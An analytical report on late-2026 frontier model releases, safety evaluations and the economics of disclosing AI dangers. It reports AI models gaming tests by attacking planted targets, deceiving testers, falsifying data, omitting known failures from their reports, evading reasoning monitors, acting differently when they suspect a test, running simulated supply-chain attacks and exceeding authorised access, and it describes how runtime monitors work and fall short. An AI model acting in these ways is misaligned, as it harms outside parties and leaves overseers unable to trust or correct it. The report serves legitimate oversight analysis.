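The second comparison was a direct response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a second copy of the flag in the computer systems around the test, where the model was not supposed to look. Breaking into those systems took real effort but was easier than the assigned task. A well-behaved model should leave them alone no matter how often it fails at the assigned task.

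GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 56% of these tests, a figure OpenAI later revised slightly. Astra never attacked them; it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of tests and failed without cheating in the rest. Both models ran without the safeguards in the public product.

OpenAI says it did not train Astra on traps of this kind, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. If so, the result is some evidence that the effect of those penalties carried over to a new situation. OpenAI warned that the test used only two planted services and gave limited evidence about anything else.

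UK AISI ran a related test before the release and got a much less reassuring result. It used other AI models to simulate a difficult cybersecurity test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attack outsiders to get the answer, for instance through a supply-chain attack, which here meant slipping malicious code into open-source software that the target relied on. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

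Astra sometimes invented false identities, won the trust of the simulated developers with genuine contributions, and then submitted malicious code. This kind of behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automatic replies.

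*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher figure, taken from the report that UK AISI published in late September. The two figures must come from different runs or different ways of counting. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also makes a more important comparison, which OpenAI's system card had left out. It found that Astra ran these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI's trap test had ranked the two models in the opposite order.

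Both results could be accurate. Astra may have learned to leave the systems around a test alone without learning that the same rule covers strangers' software on the internet. It may also have treated UK AISI's simulated environment as fake, since it often considered that possibility in its reasoning and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI could not say how much this affected Astra's behavior, and pointed out that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly declaring them simulated.

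In either case, Astra's perfect record in the trap tests is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, caught Astra falsifying data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in at least 41% of samples, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for its testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

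OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra seriously misbehaved in 34 of them and Sol in 73. These were everyday tasks, so the comparison is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary office use. It is weaker evidence about how an agent behaves when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem, which is how the trouble in July began.

### What the public got

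OpenAI released Astra to everyone but kept most of its hacking ability for vetted users. One restricted ability is writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real, which helps defenders decide what to repair first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for Daybreak Blue, the company's access scheme for defenders. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to add Daybreak Blue members later.

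OpenAI had placed fewer restrictions on a weaker model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders on 10 August, three days after its warning about Astra. That model, which OpenAI had rated only High, responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. On OpenAI's test of such requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed 3.5%. The Critical rating therefore seems to have deprived defenders of some help, at least for a while.

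OpenAI made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. It also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that Astra is going beyond its instructions. The monitor can pause or end the conversation if it detects something serious. It runs alongside the model instead of checking each step in advance, so Astra can do damage before the monitor reacts. For some requests that business customers send through the API, the monitor can raise an alarm but cannot automatically stop the work. OpenAI conceded that its evaluations show a substantial drop in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals about what the model is doing.

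### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI's staff argued in an internal Safeguards Report that Astra's safeguards met the framework's "sufficiently minimize" standard. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on that report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The report contains details that could help attackers, and the public received a summary in the system card.

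This followed OpenAI's published procedure, but the framework did not specify what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI set that standard in August, while it was building the safeguards, and then judged for itself whether it had met it. It considered three kinds of disaster: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in at major financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. It did not publish how likely each was before and after the safeguards, or what likelihood it would have considered too high.

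Outsiders can therefore read much of the evidence without being able to tell whether Astra passed. OpenAI did not publish what result would have stopped the launch. If one of the four outside groups had found a serious jailbreak, OpenAI would presumably have fixed it and tested again. But OpenAI did not say whether it would still have released the model if Astra had refused 80% of the jailbreak prompts instead of 91.5%.

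### UK AISI's test in December

On 1 December, almost three months after the release, UK AISI published much stronger evidence about what Astra can do. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the small, poorly defended network that Mythos Preview took over in April, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), specialists reviewed the design as they would for a real business.

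The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the original Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

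The test conditions made the models' task easier. UK AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended. A real company might have noticed the intrusion within five hours. Still, the models had to find their own way through a network that professionals had tried to secure, and luck is unlikely to explain their success in all 23 completed runs.

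UK AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result also fills a gap in OpenAI's evidence, because the company's experts had tested mainly for the first condition, by having Astra find and exploit flaws in individual products. Taking over a whole network from a general instruction is much closer to the second condition. A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, so it now matters less whether two products count as "many".

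As UK AISI said plainly, the test could not establish whether the release was safe, because it left out the safeguards that the release depended on. An ordinary user who asked the public version to attack a company would face refusals and classifiers, and might have their account suspended. The December results show how much would be at stake if a determined attacker got past these safeguards, but not how often that would happen.

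Some reports of the test were easy to misread on this point. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. This advice is sensible even if OpenAI's safeguards hold, because another developer may soon build a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

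### Restraint, or only the terms of release

Because of the threshold, OpenAI took precautions that required money and time, and it did more than a company that cared only about the launch date would have done. It paused work that fell short of the new security rules, encrypted saved copies of the model, and gave Astra to a limited group of staff before letting the rest use it as a coding agent. It ran the new monitor on public use of Astra's tools, which it said took significant computing resources. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

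It is harder to establish how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident, which also caused at least part of the longer delay to the large training runs. OpenAI would probably have taken those steps even if its framework had no Critical level, because its agents had just broken into another company. OpenAI said that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but neither its August warning nor its September announcement gave an earlier planned launch date, so the threshold could have delayed the release by several weeks or only a few days.

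The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model at the Critical level once the safeguards were adequate, so releasing Astra did not break the rule. In this case the rule mainly set conditions for release, and OpenAI decided the most important ones after it knew which model they would apply to. If it had set them a year earlier, for example by requiring the safeguards to withstand a skilled outside team for a certain number of hours, Astra might still have passed, but people outside the company could have checked whether it met them.

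The threshold did give OpenAI's staff a reason to stop and raise the alarm within a day of reaching their conclusion, even though they could not yet prove that the danger was real. It also publicly committed the company to finishing the assessment. Without the threshold, the same test results might have led to better safeguards but no announcement, and UK AISI would have had no rating to check in December.

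Whether the rule can hold a model back for longer depends on what OpenAI does when the safeguards are not ready after a month. OpenAI faced a similar decision the same autumn with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

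## GPT-6.1 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Model 2: three more models held back

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra went on general release, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it had behaved worse than the previous one. Two days later, Google restricted its best model, Gemini 4 Argon, saying it wanted to keep the model away from hackers. Anthropic had already disclosed in August that its staff were using a model stronger than any it sold. It called this model Model 2, described it as one of many experiments, and had no plans to release it.

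### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

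Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a narrower account. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

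An agent that keeps trying after every failure is more useful, but it is also more likely to try something nobody allowed. Inaccurate reporting makes this worse, because a user who hands over a long task mostly sees the agent's final summary and may never learn of an unauthorised step that the summary leaves out.

The concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra were about the model's own conduct, whereas the companies had restricted earlier models mainly because of what people might do with them. OpenAI's safety framework has no threshold for honesty or staying within instructions, so the "bar" that Jain mentioned was probably a separate standard or the judgement of OpenAI's staff. Beaumont attributes the concerns to the company's researchers but does not say who made the decision.

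OpenAI gave no scores when it announced the decision and does not appear to have published any since, so the size of the problem is unclear. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record in OpenAI's trap test, so if GPT-6.1 Astra took the same test, a single violation would have been a worse result. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests that the model fell only slightly short, but the reports of attempted deception suggest a more serious problem.

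### What experts made of the decision

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from British academics the next day. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests. But he wanted independent oversight of such decisions and pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying in scope. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and argued for enforceable rules led by governments, because companies' talk of slowing down had brought little change.

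Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought the decision should hardly need debating, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. The comparison is a good argument for holding back a faulty model, but it assumes that someone has measured how often the brakes fail. OpenAI had presumably made the equivalent measurement for its model, but outsiders had only the company's statement that the result was bad.

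Baronchelli also raised the problem of how agents behave in groups, which a score for a single agent would not have settled. His team's research found that testing each agent alone cannot always predict how agents will behave together, and that the number of agents can change the outcome. A slight tendency to overstep could therefore matter more when agents work in swarms, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face.

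The timing also gave reason for suspicion. OpenAI confirmed the decision just before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting on AI, when companies were under pressure to show restraint. It had also launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so it had something new to sell. These circumstances don't make the test results false, but they do mean that the decision hurt OpenAI less than cancelling a flagship model normally would.

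### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version of Astra to reach the public, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Since OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from the card that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An agent might hand over a program without mentioning that it never got one part to run. The version OpenAI released was thus also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one form of honest reporting, which was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

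OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently. The decline may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, or limited to omissions, while GPT-6.1 Astra's included outright falsehoods. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra did better or the company loosened its standard.

The card's main findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra and do not explain how OpenAI corrected the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security, partly against unauthorised behaviour by the models themselves. Some of the change was therefore in the controls around the model, which is sensible because Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the cause.

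The reassuring results are harder to trust because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that since evaluations become more misleading as models improve, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. His conclusion may be too strong, but a model that recognises tests more often could well behave better in them than in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that it rated High for AI self-improvement, so those results mattered more than before.

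### Disclosure without a deadline

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports that the pause followed the company's disclosure of several cases in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by accessing government websites without authorisation. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026), a less authoritative account, refers to US and Australian government systems.

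Beaumont does not date the incidents. If they happened before 3 September, customers and officials had to judge the release of GPT-6 Astra without knowing about them. A company can have legitimate reasons to delay disclosure, because it needs to find out what happened and the owners of the affected systems may need time to repair them. But when disclosure is voluntary, the company alone decides how long to wait, and it can hold bad news until it has a remedy to announce. To judge whether OpenAI was prompt, outsiders would need to know when each incident occurred, when staff noticed it and when they told the government concerned.

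*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, describes a case from that report in which Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. This appears to be the lapse covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Its earlier reassurance had been wrong for months, although the company may have believed it. Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic noticed the problem, so a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have helped.

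### Thirteen days of restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on 30 September as a tool for programming, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, gave this reason for restricting access: "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach" (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Hürriyet Daily News). Google was concerned that hackers would misuse the model. It made the decision itself and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access.

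The first users came from Google's Fairwind Program, a trusted access scheme for cyber defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google gave a select group of them the model without its cybersecurity guardrails. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says the programme has more than 650 partners, including operators of power, telephone, health and financial networks. Each partner must limit access to its own security teams and protect their accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication.

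On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use Argon. The restriction had lasted 13 days, compared with the nine weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and its release of a similar model to the public.

The thirteen days before the public release gave defenders very little time. Google reported that Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use, but flaws also have to be repaired, and in Project Glasswing repairs had lagged far behind discoveries. Few organisations could have used Argon to find their weaknesses, repair them and distribute the repairs in that time. Google may have used the delay to finish testing its safeguards, which would better justify so short a period.

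Google gave the defenders a version without cyber guardrails. The public version, much like Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, relies on safeguards to prevent misuse. The unguarded version remains restricted, so how well the safeguards work matters more than the 13 days.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, came out after the restriction was announced. It covers dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and includes tests by outsiders, attempts to jailbreak the model and checks for deliberate underperformance. It also assesses whether Google could lose control of the model. Google concluded that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research as a whole, although it was automating some parts with people still involved.

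When a company restricts a model only until launch, the evidence at least becomes public soon. Google had to make a case for Argon's safety within weeks, and anyone with an account could then begin to test it.

### The risk report on Model 2

Anthropic made no such promise for Model 2. It disclosed the model on 14 August in its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, so without the Risk Reports the public might never have heard of Model 2.

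Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for programming, longer autonomous agent tasks and generating data. If Anthropic trains later models on that data, Model 2 could influence products that millions of people use, even if it is never released.

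Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. It did not say it was withholding the model because of a danger. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless attributes the decision to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic's report did raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But a company may also hold back a model because it is too expensive to run or is only a step towards a better one.

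Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Staff could see in their daily work that Model 2 was an improvement, but the tests meant to warn of danger could not measure by how much.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's main software. The company thought AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Since its threshold refers to a doubling of progress, the rating depended on an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, and outsiders can't observe the actual speed either. Google's conclusion about Argon sounds less worrying, but the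 two companies may have measured different things, since AI can speed up many tasks while people still limit the overall pace.

Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to check a draft of the report against internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess Anthropic's account of Claude models. It described the draft as largely faithful but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that the review rated among the most informative.

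Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms. They should be taken seriously because they went against the company's interest, whereas a favourable review from its own model would have been very weak evidence. The leak of evaluations is particularly worrying because it can inflate a model's scores and may also teach the model to recognise when it is being tested.

Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He called the report moderately good news, assuming the company was not leaving out the worst. Readers have to make the same assumption about Model 2 and have few ways to test it.

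### Why a withheld model is harder to judge

Outsiders start looking for a model's faults as soon as a company releases it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. They can test an unreleased model only if the company lets them, and the company can set the terms. UK AISI's simulations were much less reassuring about GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI's own trap test had been, and a similar gap in Anthropic's tests of Model 2 could easily go unnoticed.

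Access to documents helps outside reviewers less than access to the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* has no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but says METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating for automated research based on the original report alone. It also cites further evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. Much less evidence of this kind will appear for a model that stays inside the company.

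Withholding a model also addresses only some of the danger. It keeps the model from criminals, so it made sense for Argon and Mythos Preview. It does much less about a model that exceeds its authority, the fault OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, because such a model can do damage wherever it runs. The Hugging Face break-in and Mythos Preview's sandbox escape both happened during tests, with no customer involved. Jain said OpenAI was committed to safety both in its own testing and in users' hands, but in the statement Beaumont reports, she does not say whether staff would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

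The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's disclosure in early September that a stronger model had been in training since 28 August, and takes this model to be GPT-6.1 Astra. If that is right, OpenAI trained, tested and rejected a successor to GPT-6 Astra within about a month, while outsiders were still analysing GPT-6 Astra itself.

A company can also gain an advantage from a model it never sells. An AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios in August that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if its rivals slowed down while it kept going internally. That prediction is speculative, but heavy internal use of Model 2 could speed up work on its successors. Outsiders therefore can't infer from the decision not to release Model 2 whether Anthropic was slowing down.

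Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

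Employees know things that no published report contains, and they have little to gain commercially from calling their own products unsafe. But Axios did not establish how many shared these fears, and the public has no test results to compare them with. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The incidents at both companies support Anthropic's point, which also applies to Model 2, a model Anthropic's staff were using heavily in August.

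## What companies gain and lose by reporting dangers

OpenAI could have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra without explaining why, and Anthropic could have chosen not to disclose how it used Model 2 in its daily work. Economists have studied when sellers volunteer bad news about their products since the early 1980s. Their models fit AI companies fairly well. When they don't, it is usually because outsiders know too little about what a company has tested.

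### When silence gives a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and cannot lie on the label, but may be vague or leave the label off. If a box is labeled "at least six" apples, a sensible buyer assumes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes that a box without a label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so every label gives the true number.

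In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman or a regulated company chooses what to show a buyer or a regulator.

Suppose a test rates a model's danger as 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely. The company wants to look safe, it cannot lie about the result, and everyone knows it ran the test. If it always kept quiet, people would assume the average, 50. A company that found 0 would then look more dangerous than its result shows, so it publishes. People would now assume that a silent company found 50 or 100, an average of 75, so a company that found 50 publishes too. After that, people would assume that any silent company found 100. The public therefore learns every result, even though no law requires publication.

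This depends on readers being suspicious, and a customer who doesn't notice a missing test has no reason to be. Readers must also be able to tell when a company is withholding information. Milgrom admitted that this was an extreme assumption, since it means the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

He also analysed a seller who has many pieces of data but can show only a few of them. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This is a good rule for reading a system card, but readers can apply it only if they know how many tests the company ran.

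### When nobody knows whether a company tested

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the business. His explanation was that investors can't tell a manager who has bad news from one who has no news.

In the example, suppose there is an even chance that the company never ran the test. A company that found 100 can now stay silent and be mistaken for one that didn't test. Half of all companies have no result, and their average danger is 50. Another sixth (a third of the half that tested) found 100 and hide it. The average danger among silent companies is therefore (½ × 50 + ⅙ × 100) ÷ (½ + ⅙) = 62.5. A company that found 50 still publishes, because 50 is better than 62.5, but one that found 100 gains by staying silent.

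The more likely it is that a company tested, the worse its silence looks:

| Chance that the company tested | Danger that silence implies | Share of silent companies hiding a 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.8 | 4% |
| 50% | 62.5 | 25% |
| 90% | 87.5 | 75% |
| 100% | 100 | 100% |

A legal duty to test models would make a company's silence about the results more suspicious, even if it had no duty to publish them. Of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute compared in 2025, only Anthropic got credit for an uplift trial. The other six may never have run one, or may have run one and disliked the result. If a law had required all seven to run the trial, the silence of those six would have damaged them much more, because outsiders would have had more reason to suspect bad results.

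A legal duty to report test results would have to specify the test in some detail, because otherwise a company could run a weak one and honestly report a result of 0. People outside the company would also need to know which tests the law required and when they were due.

### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom both assumed that sellers can't lie, which is reasonable for goods that buyers can check, such as apples. Grossman's contrasting example was a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't easily verify that claim, partly because "best" is vague. Some statements in safety reports are also hard to verify. Anthropic's low rating for automated research, for example, rested partly on staff interviews that it could not publish.

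In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed claims that are free to make and that nobody can check. A company that always wants to look as safe as possible would claim the lowest risk whatever it had found, so listeners would ignore the claim and keep their original estimate. If the two sides' interests partly overlap, rough claims can still be credible. An AI company doesn't want a catastrophe either, so it may have good reason to distinguish honestly between "low" and "high" risk. It would still be tempted to understate an exact figure, and the more its interests differ from the public's, the less precise its credible claims can be. The difference between "very low" and "low" in a company's own risk rating probably deserves little weight unless the company also shows the evidence.

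Grossman suggested a warranty for cases like this. A car buyer can't inspect the quality of a car's construction but can see when it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns, and a seller who refuses looks suspicious. AI companies could offer something similar for ordinary failures, but a promise to pay for the worst ones would be empty. In the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

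### Danger as a selling point

Companies have a reason to make their models look harmless, but they can also benefit from reporting a dangerous capability. A model that can break into a web browser is probably also very good at programming, and customers pay for that.

Suppose the company cares only about looking capable, and readers treat danger as proof of ability. It will publish a 50 or a 100 and hide a 0. With an even chance that it never tested, the expected score of a silent company is now (½ × 50 + ⅙ × 0) ÷ (½ + ⅙) = 37.5, so silence suggests a disappointing model rather than a hidden danger. Real companies want both to reassure regulators and to impress investors, which makes their silence harder to interpret than in either version of the example.

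Sceptics dismissed the warnings about GPT-2 as advertising, and later those about Mythos Preview. The State of AI, a commentary site, says the same of Anthropic's warnings in general. It argues that for five years talk of existential risk had very little downside for the company and set it apart as the careful laboratory. The reputation also helped with hiring, and the site mentions an employee who joined in 2026 because of it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said that AI companies were trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

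The charge that companies report dangers to advertise their models is plausible for reports about ability, such as the number of exploits a model wrote, but much less so for reports of misbehaviour or failed safeguards. Customers are unlikely to buy an agent because it deceived its testers, or to trust a company more because it discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters. When a company volunteers such a problem, readers can be fairly confident that it happened, though it may have been worse than the company says. Readers should also consider whether a report of impressive hacking skill is exaggerated, which is why UK AISI's own tests of Mythos Preview were so useful.

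Ferguson's accusation could apply to either kind of report, since any frightening finding might increase support for regulation. So far, though, Anthropic's openness has brought it more trouble from the government than protection from competitors.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough idea of how a company writes about danger when the law penalises omissions. The State of AI considers its warnings more meaningful than earlier ones because Anthropic made them under legal liability. Liability does discourage false statements, but it also encourages a company to list every risk, since it can be sued for leaving one out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share sale. With so many warnings, the inclusion of any one risk is little evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes it. Mowshowitz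 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. This is to be expected, because the investors reading it would bear those costs.

### Which restrictions cost enough to be believed

A company can support a warning by doing something expensive, which economists call a costly signal. Milgrom describes the standard example, from Michael Spence's work in 1973, in which talented workers get more education to show employers their talent. The signal works because education comes more easily to them. If it were equally hard for everyone, less talented workers would get just as much, and employers would learn nothing from it.

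An AI company's restriction is convincing only if a company that didn't believe its own warning would lose by imposing it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $10 million and withholding a model loses $15 million in sales. A company with a harmless model would lose $5 million overall by withholding it, so it sells. A company that expects its model to cause $8 million in legal claims avoids those too, and comes out $3 million ahead by withholding. Outsiders can then tell the two companies apart by whether they withhold. If withholding loses only $5 million in sales, both companies do it and outsiders learn nothing from the restriction.

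By this standard, most of the restrictions so far were weak signals. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so restricting the model lost it no sales. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4 to anyone who wanted it, and Google held back Gemini 4 Argon for only 13 days. Restricting Model 2 is no signal at all if, as Anthropic says, the company never intended to sell it.

Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic more. The company gave up nine weeks of general sales and offered up to $100 million of free usage. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the quarter before. That implies about $11.6 billion for the quarter in which Anthropic restricted the model, so the free usage was worth less than 1% of that revenue. The lost sales may have been worth far more, unless Anthropic lacked the chips to serve those customers anyway. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1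 Astra is probably its strongest signal, because it had planned to launch the model within weeks, though it had just released two other models.

Safeguards that keep costing money may be more convincing evidence that a company believes in a danger than a short delay is. Mowshowitz mentions Fable's "data retention issues" among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter. If he means the 30-day retention rule that came in with Fable 5, Anthropic was losing business to a precaution it could have dropped at any time. It would have had little reason to keep the rule if it thought jailbreaks were harmless.

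Holding back a model will cost a company more once it sells shares to the public. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI releases a more powerful model while Anthropic waits, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe. Restrictions would then be better evidence of what the company believes, but there would probably be fewer of them. Even a costly restriction shows only that the company believes its model is dangerous, and the company can be mistaken.

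### What others do with a published finding

Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its outspokenness, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then the government had forced Fable 5 off the market for a time.

Litigants can also use a company's findings against it. Walker reports that in September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which the company had disclosed in July. The group accused OpenAI of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". System cards and incident reports are very helpful to a plaintiff who has to prove what a company knew. A company that never ran a test is harder to accuse of ignoring the result, so this kind of liability can discourage testing as well as publication.

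Staying quiet also carries risks for companies. The day before that lawsuit, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI and cited an Axios investigation into security incidents, some of which the companies had not disclosed.

Rivals learn from a published result that an ability is achievable. They can also use a restriction in their sales pitch, as OpenAI did when it told investors that Anthropic was short of computing power.

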